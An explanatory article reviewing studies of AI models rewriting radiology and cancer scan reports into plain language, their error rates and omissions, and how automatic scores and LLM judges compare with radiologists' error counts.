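An AI rewrite makes a critical error if it names hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver, when the source report describes metastases from another organ. The two need different treatment, and a patient who looks up the diagnosis in the rewrite will read about the wrong disease.

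Reading level can't explain the gap between the models, because it was nearly the same for all three. On the Flesch reading ease scale, where 0 is hardest and 100 is easiest, the rewrites averaged between 44 and 46, compared with 17 for the source reports. The prompt asked for an eighth-grade level, but scores from 30 to 50 correspond to college-level text. GPT-4o's lack of recorded errors is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it would be at a seventh-grade level.

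The gap could also be smaller than it looks. The paper reports a p-value of 0.025 for Llama 3 against GPT-4o, so if the models were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance one time in 40. But the comparison depends on five reports in which one model made a critical error and the other didn't. If each of those errors was equally likely to come from either model, the chance that all five would come from the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The same calculation for Mixtral, which had six such reports, gives about 3%. Proff and colleagues also note that they used the same prompt for all the models, and another might have suited the open-weight models better. They still advise having a person approve every text before a patient sees it.

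### GPT-5 and weakened findings

In February 2026, Erdem, Kirilmaz and colleagues, a team in Turkey, had GPT-5 rewrite 100 shoulder MRI reports for *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* (2026). Three orthopaedic surgeons compared each rewrite with its source. All three gave at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy in 91 cases and for completeness in 86.

Twenty rewrites scored 3 or lower on at least one question. When the team checked them against the source reports, it found that every one had left out findings or understated their extent or severity. The team describes no invented diseases among them, which is an improvement on the early chatbots, but patients are least likely to notice the kinds of error that remain.

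The surgeons didn't agree on which rewrites were faulty. One of them gave 32 of the 39 low scores, and no rewrite got a low score from two surgeons on the same question. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero, partly because nearly all the scores were 4 or 5 and so varied little. But the surgeons' disagreement also means that the true number of faulty rewrites could be well above or below 20. The surgeon who gave most of the low scores may have been too strict, or the other two may have missed errors.

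Fourteen of the 100 rewrites got a low score on whether the text might mislead a patient. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (2026), breast radiologists and general practitioners read the AI-written texts before patients did, and considered 10.5% of them potentially misleading. The paper treats this as a low figure. At that rate, a clinic that sends out 1,000 results a month would send about 105 potentially misleading texts.

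The Turkish prompt also asked GPT-5 for general advice about treatment and what the patient should do or avoid. Radiology reports seldom contain such advice, so the model had to add it without information about the patient's symptoms. The surgeons took this advice into account in their overall scores, but nobody checked separately whether it was safe.

Erdem and colleagues aimed the rewrites at readers with a high-school education, well above the level recommended for patients. They also showed each of 100 volunteers from outside healthcare one rewrite. Of these volunteers, 63 were university graduates. Although 80% thought the text appropriate for patients, only 47% said they understood the terms in it.

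## Cancer scan reports rewritten for patients

A scan report for a cancer patient under treatment mainly compares the new scan with the last one. For example, a report might read, "Liver metastasis 18 mm, previously 24 mm. Lung nodule unchanged. No new lesions." If a rewrite says only that there is an 18 mm cancer in the liver and a spot in the lung, both statements are correct, but the patient can't tell that the treatment is working because the rewrite leaves out "previously 24 mm", "unchanged" and "no new lesions". Patients usually stay on the same drug if the cancer shrinks, but may change drugs or stop treatment if it grows.

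Baun, Vogsen and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective of Patients With Metastatic Breast Cancer on Electronic Access*, interviewed four women from a Danish study who had such scans every three months and read their results online. One had opened hers on a Friday afternoon, learned that her disease had progressed seriously, and spent the weekend with her family, unable to reach the hospital. After that, she waited to hear results from her doctor. A rewrite that wrongly reported stable disease as progression could cause a patient and her family the same distress.

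Rewriting software has to replace some of the radiologist's words, even at the risk of changing their meaning, because patients can misunderstand the originals. In the Minnesota survey by Gotlieb and colleagues, 21% of respondents did not know that "your tumor is progressing" was bad news, and a third did not know that "positive" lymph nodes meant the cancer had spread. The replacements must correctly convey whether the news is good or bad.

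Cancer scan reports are harder to interpret after surgery, because scar tissue can look much like a returning tumour. The radiologist may mark the difference with a single word, such as "postoperative". *Assessing Large Language Models for Oncology Data Inference From Radiology Reports* tested language models on extracting information from cancer reports, and the open models struggled to tell benign from malignant changes after surgery. People found the task hard too, and a second human review sometimes agreed with GPT-3.5 rather than with the first.

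### Two hundred patients in Munich

In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification*, Prucker and colleagues (2025) enrolled 200 adults with cancer who were having a routine CT scan to check on their disease. The trial enrolled patients at the Technical University of Munich in April and May 2025. Half received a standard report, and the other half received a rewrite by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A radiologist had to review each rewrite.

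Patients took a median of two minutes to read the rewrites and seven to read the standard reports. The rewrites had an average reading level of grade 8.9, compared with 13.7 for the standard reports. According to the Technical University of Munich's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025), 80% of patients with a rewrite found it easy to understand, compared with 9% of those with a standard report.

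The trial's main result for comprehension is an odds ratio of 13.3. Odds are the number of people who agree divided by the number who don't, so this result does not mean that patients understood 13 times as much. For the question with agreement rates of 80% and 9%, the odds are 4 and about 0.1, which gives a ratio of about 40, although only nine times as many patients agreed. All these figures come from patients' own ratings, so they measure how well patients felt they understood.

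The team assigned patients alternately instead of at random, so a doctor could tell when the next patient would get a rewrite and might hold back a worried patient for it. The trial was also open-label, meaning the team did not conceal who got which version, and patients who know they have the new version may rate it generously. These weaknesses could inflate the difference, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between 9% and 80%. A newer Munich trial, listed as *AI-written plain-language discharge summaries for people with blood and other cancers*, assigns patients at random, and there, too, a physician approves every text.

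### Errors in the Munich rewrites

Radiologists also graded the errors in the rewrites. There were 100 rewrites, so each count in the table is also a percentage. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the total, calculated from the counts.

| Type of error | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2–13% |
| Omission | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3–14% |
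| Inappropriate addition | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1–9% |

One rewrite can contain several types of error, so between 7 and 16 rewrites had errors, and between 4 and 8 had a severe one. Four rewrites had severe factual errors, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 10%. No rewrite had a severe addition, but this is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Half of the 16 entries in the table are severe. In the meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues, the pooled rate was 7.2% for all errors and 0.9% for clinically significant ones. The definitions differ, but the subject probably matters too, because most statements in a follow-up cancer report are important. Radiologists looking for dangerous mistakes may also pass over trivial ones.

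Deciding whether an addition is "inappropriate" takes judgment. In an example published by the Technical University of Munich, the radiologist had noted a small pericardial effusion, which is fluid around the heart. The rewrite told the patient about the fluid and added, "This is a common finding", a reassurance that is not in the quoted source. Yee's *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports* reproduces images apparently from the same case, a patient with a germ cell cancer that had spread to the lungs. In such a patient, fluid around the heart is occasionally a sign of cancer. The caption still describes the example as free of errors, so the radiologists seem to have accepted the reassurance as general explanation. Stricter reviewers would have counted more than three inappropriate additions.

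### What correction before release hides

Radiologists corrected the errors they found before patients received the texts. This protected the patients, but it means the reading times and ratings are for texts that an AI drafted and a radiologist approved. These results do not show whether a patient would have noticed a severe error, called the hospital about it, or arrived at the next appointment believing something false.

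The ratings might have been just as good if the errors had stayed in, because patients can find a false sentence clear. To detect the harm from such errors, researchers would have to test patients' comprehension with questions such as "Has your cancer grown since the last scan?"

Having volunteers read other people's reports would be a safe way to test comprehension. *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* describes a study in Milan that used this arrangement but asked about preferences instead. Physicians judged the AI texts "correct" or better in only 72% of their evaluations. The study then showed the same texts to 314 patients, who preferred them to the radiologists' versions in 63% of comparisons. Patients may therefore like a text that physicians have doubts about.

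In *Enhancing Physician-Patient Communication in Oncology Using GPT-4 Through Simplified Radiology Reports*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also tested a combination of AI rewriting and human editing. GPT-4 rewrote 698 cancer reports from Chinese hospitals, and three radiologists refined the results before 30 relatives of patients read them. The rewrites averaged 1,026 words and the source reports 819, yet the volunteers read the rewrites faster, in just under ten minutes instead of just over eleven. Their comprehension scores rose from 5.5 to 7.8 out of 10. Familiarity may have helped, because they had read the source reports a month earlier. It is unclear how much of the remaining improvement is due to GPT-4 and how much to the radiologists.

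### Three wrong accounts of colorectal cancer

A hospital in New Delhi built a rewriting tool on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Garg, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification* how they refined its instructions through five versions. In the final version, they told the model to explain the report as if to a 15-year-old, begin with the main result, state whether the tumour had spread, and give no treatment advice. The tool writes one explanation in English and another in Hindi.

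Two senior radiologists checked its output for 100 new CT reports on patients with colorectal cancer. About a quarter were new patients, and the rest were being followed after surgery or had stable, progressing or recurrent disease. The average accuracy score was 4.77 out of 5, and 97 reports scored at least 4. The other three had these errors:

- A Hindi explanation assumed that the patient had already had an operation.
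- An English explanation presented thickening caused by surgery as a recurrence of the cancer.
- The English and Hindi explanations of one report presented a thickened bladder wall as progression of the cancer.

The assumed operation is a hallucination that a patient would probably spot, but a patient can't check the other two errors in the same way. "Thickening" describes a finding that can come from scarring, infection, radiotherapy or a tumour, and the software rewrote it as a tumour. Both of these errors would lead a patient to believe that treatment has failed, which is about the worst mistake a follow-up report can contain.

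Two of the errors appeared in only one language. A daughter who read the English version to her mother could have described a different illness from the one in her mother's Hindi copy. A hospital that offers reports in two languages therefore has to check both versions against the original report.

The radiologists approved 92 of the 100 reports for release without changes, and the other eight needed what the paper calls minor language edits. The three inaccurate reports were very likely among those eight, since otherwise the radiologists approved false statements. If so, changing "recurrence" back to a surgical scar counted as a minor language edit, and "minor" may refer to the number of words changed rather than their importance. Other edits fixed odd wording, such as "bone freckles" for bone islands, which are harmless dense spots in a bone.

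The two radiologists settled their differences by discussion, and the team did not calculate how well they had agreed beforehand. Readers therefore cannot know how many of the errors a single radiologist would have missed, and a busy hospital is more likely to use one radiologist than two.

### Who decides that an omission is minor?

Garg and colleagues found that all 100 rewrites were complete in their core diagnostic content, meaning every finding that needed attention or could change treatment. They counted omissions of less important findings separately and found them in 39 reports:

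| Omitted finding | Reports |
|---|---|
| Changes after surgery | 12 |
| Kidney cysts | 9 |
| Enlarged organs | 7 |
| Incidental lung lesions | 6 |
| Benign bone changes | 5 |

The team had designed the tool to leave out such details so that patients could find the main message. This is reasonable for a simple kidney cyst, which is common in older people and rarely needs treatment. But the same team also defined which omissions were minor, and then reported 100% completeness. A reviewer who counted every missing finding would have put the figure at 61% or lower.

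Lung lesions are the most questionable category to leave out, because colorectal cancer often spreads to the lungs. The radiologist may have good reason to think a tiny spot is harmless, and most are. But if it has grown by the next scan, the patient will only then learn of it and may reasonably ask why nobody mentioned it before.

In one case, the radiologists approved, without changes, a rewrite that omitted some core content. The patient had extensive peritoneal carcinomatosis, cancer spread across the lining of the abdomen, and the rewrite left out a few of the affected sites. The radiologists considered this acceptable for the sake of readability. They may have been right that a full list would not change the treatment or the patient's understanding of the situation, but the omission contradicts the description of these reports as missing no cancer findings.

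Patients may also draw conclusions from what a rewrite leaves out. If one rewrite mentions a stable, harmless kidney cyst and the next doesn't, a patient may well wrongly assume that the cyst has gone. A radiologist who judges one report at a time is unlikely to notice this problem, because it depends on what the patient read in the previous report.

One remedy would be a standard sentence telling patients that the full report lists other findings the radiologist considers harmless. Garg and colleagues propose releasing the rewrite together with the source report, which makes such a sentence more useful. Without that sentence, a patient will find "renal cyst" in the original and no explanation in the plain version.

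### Summaries and full-length rewrites

*Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues, 2026) compared short and long rewrites at the Royal Marsden, a cancer hospital in London. GPT-4 wrote a summary and a full-length simplification of each of 30 lung cancer and 30 colorectal cancer CT reports. Three radiologists rated the lung rewrites and three others rated the colorectal ones, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

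The radiologists scored the summaries higher than the full-length rewrites for factual correctness and relevant clinical information in lung cancer reports, but lower on both in colorectal cancer reports. When the team combined the two groups, the differences nearly disappeared. The median score for correctness was 4.33 for both versions, and the score for relevant information was 4.50 for summaries and 4.67 for full-length rewrites.

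The two groups had opposite patterns, which cancelled out when the groups were combined. The paper suggests that this may be a case of Simpson's paradox, but in that paradox the groups share a pattern that disappears or reverses when they are combined. A hospital that looked only at the combined figures might conclude that length makes no difference, when it mattered in both groups.

The radiologists' written comments help to explain the scores. The table gives the number of comments of each kind.

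| Comment | Lung, summary | Lung, full-length | Colorectal, summary | Colorectal, full-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually incorrect | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Missing information | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Misleading simplification | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Terms still too complex | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The long lung rewrites drew twice as many comments about factual errors as the summaries, perhaps because each extra sentence can introduce an error. But shortening can also introduce errors. One colorectal summary gave a radiologist the false impression that there was stable disease outside the liver. Another left out lymphangitis, which in a cancer patient usually means that the cancer is spreading through the lymph vessels of the lungs.

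Some errors had more to do with word choice than length. A full-length rewrite described bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs as "lung cancer spots", which could make a patient think they had a second cancer. A summary described a haemangioma, a harmless knot of blood vessels in the liver, as a "tumour". The term is technically correct, but without "benign" it is frightening for a cancer patient to read.

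The lung radiologists gave summaries the higher score for relevant information, even though a full-length version should contain at least as much. They were rating whether each version "includes relevant clinical information", which a radiologist could judge by looking for missing facts or by considering whether the included facts were worth having. In the second case, a short text without clutter deserves a higher score, so the rating is a poor substitute for a count of omissions.

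No radiologist rated both groups, so differences between the groups could also come from either the type of cancer or the radiologists' preferences. The two versions differed in more than length. The prompt for summaries included three examples and asked for professional language that someone could easily explain to a patient, while the other prompt asked for simple language that a patient could understand alone. This difference in wording probably explains why the summaries drew twice as many complaints about complex terms.

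Three patient representatives then read 20 of the reports in all versions and preferred the full-length rewrites. The team had selected reports whose rewrites the radiologists had scored above 4 for correctness, so the representatives were comparing accurate texts, much as the Munich patients read corrected ones. All three had experience with imaging research and may have wanted more detail than most patients. One wrote that they would want the full report but their husband would want the summary. A radiologist found one summary too detailed and wanted to know only whether the disease was better or worse, plus any important incidental findings.

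### Who has time to check?

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that radiologists are too overworked to check every rewrite and that the software must become safe enough to need little manual checking. Prucker and colleagues consider specialist review essential, and their error counts support this for now. At least four of 100 rewrites had a severe fault, so a hospital that dropped the review would soon send a patient seriously wrong information about their cancer. Newer models may make fewer such errors than Llama 3.3, but a hospital would have to measure that on its own cancer reports before relaxing the check.

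The review also needs more than a quick read, since omissions were as common as factual errors in Munich. The radiologist who wrote the report could review the rewrite fastest, just after signing the original. Software can't easily take over this job. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, the model that had written the Munich rewrites did poorly at finding errors in radiology reports.

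Patients can also paste a report into a chatbot themselves, but then nobody checks the result. The Munich team advises against it. None of the 38 studies in the meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues examined patients doing this with their own reports, according to the article *LLMs simplify radiology reports for patients*.

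## Automatic scores tested against radiologists' error counts

Before a hospital lets software check AI-written text, someone has to compare the software's scores with radiologists' judgments. The best-known test is ReXVal, a set of chest X-ray reports in which six radiologists counted the errors. It was built to evaluate systems that write reports from images, so it contains no rewrites. But later tests followed its design, and researchers have used some of the same scores on rewrites.

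### Six radiologists and 200 pairs of reports

Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, started with 50 chest X-ray examinations picked at random from MIMIC-CXR, the collection on which He and colleagues had trained their rewriting system. The radiologist's impression of each examination served as the reference report. The team used software to search more than 180,000 other reports for the one that scored highest against each reference. They did this with four different scores, which gave 200 pairs.

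Each "candidate", the text under test, is a radiologist's report about a different patient, and no AI wrote any of these texts. The team wanted candidates close enough to the reference for radiologists to pinpoint the errors, and the report a score rates highest also shows which errors that score misses. One reference mentioned low lung volumes on both sides, crowded markings and collapsed tissue at the base of both lungs. The report that one score rated highest had the low volumes but no collapse.

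The radiologists did not know which score had picked which candidate. They counted clinically significant and insignificant errors of six types:

- a finding that is not in the reference
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan

The list has no category for changes in certainty, so a radiologist who saw "possible pneumonia" become "pneumonia" had to record the error under another category or ignore it.

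### Counting words

Suppose the reference is "No pneumothorax. Small left effusion." A pneumothorax is air leaked into the space around a lung, which can make the lung collapse. A harmless paraphrase would be "There is no evidence of pneumothorax. A small effusion is present on the left." A dangerous version changes only the first word, giving "New pneumothorax. Small left effusion."

The paraphrase contains all five words of the reference but has 14 words in total. The dangerous version has five words and shares four of them. A common way to score word overlap is F1:

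F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reference + words in the other text)

The paraphrase scores 2 × 5 / (5 + 14), or 0.53, while the dangerous version scores 2 × 4 / (5 + 5), or 0.80.

ROUGE-L and BLEU, two scores from general language research, also depend on word order. Instead of counting all shared words, ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. BLEU measures what share of the candidate's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. ReXVal used a form of BLEU that multiplies the share for single words by the share for pairs of neighbouring words, then takes the square root. For the dangerous version, that is the square root of 4/5 × 3/4, or about 0.77.

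| Score | Harmless paraphrase | Dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on single words | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| BLEU with word pairs | 0 | 0.77 |

The paraphrase scores zero on BLEU because it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the reference. All three scores are higher for the text that wrongly reports a collapsed lung than for the paraphrase.

### Comparing meanings and findings

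BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and the software matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. According to the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, this can produce a high score for "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which share only one word. BERTScore may also reward plausible but false statements, according to the same review. Opposites such as "small" and "large" appear in similar contexts, so the model may give them similar numbers.

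RadGraph F1 compares clinical statements. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains that software first turns each report into a graph, with medical terms as points and the relations between them as lines. It then calculates one F1 for the points and one for the lines, and averages them. In the example, the reference has four points: "small", "left", "effusion" and "pneumothorax", which is labelled "absent". Two lines link the effusion to its size and side. If the software reads the paraphrase correctly, it builds the same graph, and the score is 1. The dangerous version adds a fifth point, "new", and changes the pneumothorax label to "present". Three points still match, for an F1 of 0.67, and two of its three lines match, for an F1 of 0.80. The average is 0.73.

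RadGraph F1 therefore ranks the two versions correctly. But terms have to match word for word, so writing "trace" instead of "small" would lower the score even when a radiologist means the same thing by both.

The fourth score in ReXVal compares the disease labels that CheXbert assigns, much like He and colleagues' label match.

In the team's first analysis, Kendall's tau between each score and the number of significant errors was 0.50 for BERTScore, 0.46 for RadGraph F1, 0.45 for BLEU and 0.42 for CheXbert. Ties aside, a tau of 0.5 means the score puts three out of four pairs of reports in the same order as the radiologists do. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* called existing scores' performance "good but not great" and noted that they did not reliably identify clinical errors.

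Reports selected using BLEU contained an average of 0.81 false findings each, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.43 for RadGraph. But when the team used BERTScore to evaluate real report-writing systems, at least one scored no higher than a method that chose a report at random. A metric's correlation with radiologists' error counts on one kind of text may therefore not hold on another.

The team also built a combined score, RadCliQ, by fitting a formula to the radiologists' counts. Its first version was:

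predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

Both scores are in standard deviations from their average, so the formula predicts 1.6 errors for a report with average scores and 0.6 for a report one standard deviation better on both. Later versions of RadCliQ combine all four scores, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. For the total number of errors, the first version reached a tau of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for BERTScore alone. The gain is small, especially since the team fitted and tested the formula on the same 200 reports.

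### Language models that list the errors

An LLM judge reads both texts and writes down what is wrong. *GREEN* (2024) took over ReXVal's six error types. GPT-4 compared reports with altered versions, and its answers became training material for a smaller model. The judge lists significant errors, insignificant errors and matched findings, so a reader can see why a report lost points. The score is

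GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

The harmless paraphrase has two matched findings and no errors, so it scores 1. The dangerous version has one matched finding and one significant error, so it scores 0.5. A wrongly reported pneumothorax lowers the score as much as any other significant error.

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) added weights for how dangerous each abnormal finding is. Its judge, which runs on GPT-5.2, assigns the weights: 1 if the finding is urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but not immediately, 0.25 if it needs no action but is worth recording, and 0 if it is expected or benign. The patient's age and the reason for the scan can change the weight. Calcium in the aorta, for instance, has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may need action in a 25-year-old.

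For a finding of weight w that both reports contain, the candidate earns

credit = w × w / (w + e)

where e is 0.5 for each significant mistake in its details, such as the wrong side. The score is the total credit minus the weight of the false findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference. If the result is negative, the software calculates how far the false findings outweigh the credit, A, and the score becomes −A / (1 + A), which never falls below −1.

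Suppose the judge gives the small effusion a weight of 0.5 and a new pneumothorax a weight of 1. The paraphrase scores 1. The dangerous version gets 0.5 credit for the effusion but loses 1 for the false pneumothorax, so A is 0.5 and the score is −0.33. A candidate that put the effusion on the wrong side but made no other error would score 0.5.

A candidate report that lists no abnormalities scores 0 if the reference contains an abnormality that matters. The team chose this zero point because radiologists typically start from a normal template and add findings. It can make comparisons between patients strange. If the only finding is a life-threatening pneumothorax and the candidate misses it, the score is 0. If the X-ray is normal and the candidate falsely lists a harmless extra rib (weight 0.25), the score is −0.2. A hospital that averaged these scores would treat the false rib as the worse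 mistake.

Baharoon and colleagues also wrote RadJudge, a test of 30 cases in which three chest radiologists agreed on how to rank several candidate reports. CRIMSON ranked all 30 cases correctly, GREEN 10, BERTScore 6 and ROUGE-L 2. But the test's categories include "patient context sensitivity" and "clinical significance weighting", features the team had built into CRIMSON, so the result mainly confirms that the design works as intended and is weaker evidence that CRIMSON is three times as good as GREEN.

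CRIMSON and GREEN perform similarly on ReXVal. Across the four sets of 50 candidates, CRIMSON's tau with significant errors ranges from 0.61 to 0.71 and GREEN's from 0.62 to 0.70. On the candidates selected using BLEU, ROUGE-L matches CRIMSON at 0.67. RadCliQ reaches only 0.12 to 0.35 in the same comparison, even though its developers fitted it to these reports, so a difference in the software may explain its low values.

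### How far the radiologists agreed

Li and colleagues compared the radiologists' raw error counts in ReXVal with each other. For significant errors, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and the set of reports. For insignificant errors, it stayed below 0.33 and was sometimes negative. The radiologists gave no reasons, so nobody can tell why one called an error significant and another did not.

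Researchers usually compare a score with the average of the six counts, which is steadier than any single count. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, estimates how steady. For missing findings, the correlation between two radiologists averages 0.43, which gives

reliability of the average = 6 × 0.43 / (1 + 5 × 0.43) = 0.82

Even a flawless score would be expected to correlate with such an average at only about 0.91, the square root of 0.82. When Baharoon and colleagues used CRIMSON's weighted error count instead of its final score, Pearson's r with the radiologists' counts was already 0.86 to 0.91. The maximum may be slightly higher for total errors, because radiologists may agree better on the total than on the count of one type. Even so, ReXVal can no longer do much to separate the best automatic scores.

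### Dangerous changes and harmless ones

ReEvalMed, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests a simpler ability: telling a dangerous change from a harmless one. It has 400 pairs of reports, half with a clinically significant error and half with a harmless change. These are the average scores, where 100 is a perfect match:

| Score | Pairs with a significant error | Pairs with a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
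| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

The first four scores are higher for the dangerous reports than for the harmless ones, as word overlap was in the pneumothorax example. GREEN scores are about the same for both. However, the team deliberately made the test harder by keeping most of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors and cutting it down in the harmless pairs, so that a score could not do well just because two reports looked alike. One altered phrase makes up a larger share of a short text, so part of the gap comes from the length of the texts.

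Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, turned the benchmark into a yes-or-no test. A judge had to flag the 200 pairs with significant errors and accept the 200 harmless ones. For numeric scores, the team chose the cut-off that maximized the lower of the two success rates. The general-purpose chatbots needed no cut-off, because they labelled each difference as critical, significant or insignificant.

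| Judge | Significant errors flagged (%) | Harmless changes accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| BERTScore | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| RadGraph F1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| GREEN | 53.5 | 41.5 |
| CRIMSON | 75.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0 | 57.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.0 |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in both columns. BLEU does so much worse that reversing its scores would give the right answer 81% of the time, which shows how strongly the difference in text length affects this benchmark. The chatbots' results are more informative because a judge that lists individual errors is less affected by how much of the text has changed.

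Most of the chatbots caught nearly every dangerous error but also flagged harmless changes in wording. Lu and colleagues tried to correct this by having the model find the differences in one step and grade them in another. This did not help every model. GPT-5.1 accepted 69.5% of the harmless changes, up from 42.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 84% to 51%.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the problem. It classes a pair as harmless if the judge lists at least one insignificant difference and nothing worse. The published formula does not cover cases where the judge finds no error, which is a valid answer when only the style has changed. If the team counted such answers as wrong, some judges raised fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

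The team also trained MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, on 4,000 artificial pairs. Training raised the share of significant errors it flagged from 49% to 75.5%, and the share of harmless changes it accepted from 9% to 80%. These results are practically the same as those of the CRIMSON version in the table, which is also based on MedGemma but was trained on 140,000 pairs.

Most of the judges were perfect or nearly perfect on a second benchmark of 50 cases. Those reports were short and simple, and came from the Indiana collection that He and colleagues had used. A hospital that tested a judge only on reports like these would learn little about how well the judge handles complicated ones.

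### When a clinician disputes the label

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 4,000 training pairs, each labeled as a significant or insignificant change. A clinician checked 400 of them and objected to 28 (7%). In some of these, the model had failed to insert an error. One pair consisted of two identical reports, and the model's notes showed that it had abandoned its attempt halfway. In others, the change was not of the intended type. For example, one supposed negation error only changed "In comparison with" to "Compared with".

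The clinician also disputed some severity labels. In one pair, the source report ruled out free air in the abdomen, but the altered version said that the image was too blurred to exclude it and recommended another one. This change was labelled "significant", but the clinician disagreed because the patient would only need a repeat image. In a similar case, a normal chest X-ray became one that could not exclude a pneumothorax, and the clinician again considered the change insignificant.

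The clinician had a point, since the altered reports invent no disease, but they could still change a patient's care. Free air in the abdomen can mean a perforated bowel, which is an emergency, so a doctor who reads that it cannot be excluded may well act at once. Even an unnecessary repeat scan would make the error clinically significant under the common definition, which includes changes to follow-up. The patient would also lose the reassurance of a normal result.

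Some of ReEvalMed's own labels may be too lenient. It lists changing "A possible infiltrate is suggested" to "An infiltrate is likely present" as a harmless change. An infiltrate is a hazy area in the lung that often means infection, and a doctor might start antibiotics if one is "likely" but wait if it is only "possible". A rewrite that changed the certainty this way would have failed under He and colleagues' rule, but a judge that applied this stricter standard would lose a point in ReEvalMed.

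### Beyond the chest

Nearly all of this evidence comes from chest X-rays. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges more widely, using two datasets. One, from *RadEval* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), contains chest reports in which experts marked more than 450 significant errors. The other, RaTE-Eval, covers nine kinds of imaging and 22 parts of the body, and experts gave each report an overall score from 0 to 5.

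Bologna and colleagues also proposed their own judge, VERT. It uses GREEN's instructions but has the model assign an overall score between 0 and 1 directly, instead of calculating one from the error counts. The table gives the range of Kendall's tau across GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Judge | RadEval (error counts) | RaTE-Eval (overall scores) |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.29–0.33 | 0.34–0.43 |
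| GREEN, errors only | 0.51–0.56 | 0.19–0.25 |
| CRIMSON | 0.20–0.26 | 0.22–0.30 |
| VERT | 0.33–0.37 | 0.43–0.45 |

CRIMSON's correlations are less than half what they were on ReXVal. The comparison is not quite fair, because CRIMSON's makers used a different model, but it suggests that rules written for chest X-rays and tested on 50 of them may not work as well on other reports. A plain count of the errors GREEN finds agrees best with experts who counted errors and worst with experts who gave an overall score, so an automatic judge's correlation depends partly on what the radiologists were asked to do.

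Newer models and longer reasoning did not always improve agreement with radiologists. With the VERT instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the much older GPT-4.1 mini on RaTE-Eval, at 0.447. With the GREEN instructions, Claude Opus fell from 0.45 to 0.20 when the team raised its reasoning effort from low to high. Agreement also varied with the type of scan and the body part. For VERT running on GPT-4.1, tau was 0.56 for CT and 0.46 for MRI. It was 0.65 for the spine and 0.14 for the neck, though only 11 reports covered the neck.

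The team then planted one to three errors in each of a set of reports to see whether the judges could count them. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible. The judges detected most of the invented findings. But when the team removed more than one finding, every judge counted too few omissions.

The instructions may contribute to this. GREEN's prompt includes an instruction to count findings missing from the candidate, but a later note, which also appears in VERT's prompt, limits the evaluation to findings that appear in both reports. A model that followed the note literally would never report an omission.

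### From separate reports to rewrites

In all these tests, the judge compares a text with a reference report, and the two can differ without either being wrong. A rewrite can instead be compared with its source report, which makes the judge's task clearer because the source contains every finding the rewrite should include.

The allowances CRIMSON makes for separately written reports therefore become weaknesses when it scores rewrites. It ignores normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they mention, so it would not have deducted anything when one of the rewrites that He and colleagues published left out a normal heart outline. Nor would it have penalized a rewrite for adding "your spleen is normal" to a report that never mentioned the spleen. Benign findings have a weight of zero, so the omission of kidney cysts from Garg and colleagues' rewrites would probably not have lowered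 the score either.

Word-overlap scores carry over worst to plain-language rewrites, which aim to replace the radiologist's words, so each improvement lowers the score. RadGraph F1 has a similar problem because it does not match "fluid around the lung" with "effusion". These scores are more useful when the rewrite keeps the technical vocabulary, as in a structured template, but even then one changed word can matter more than twenty others.

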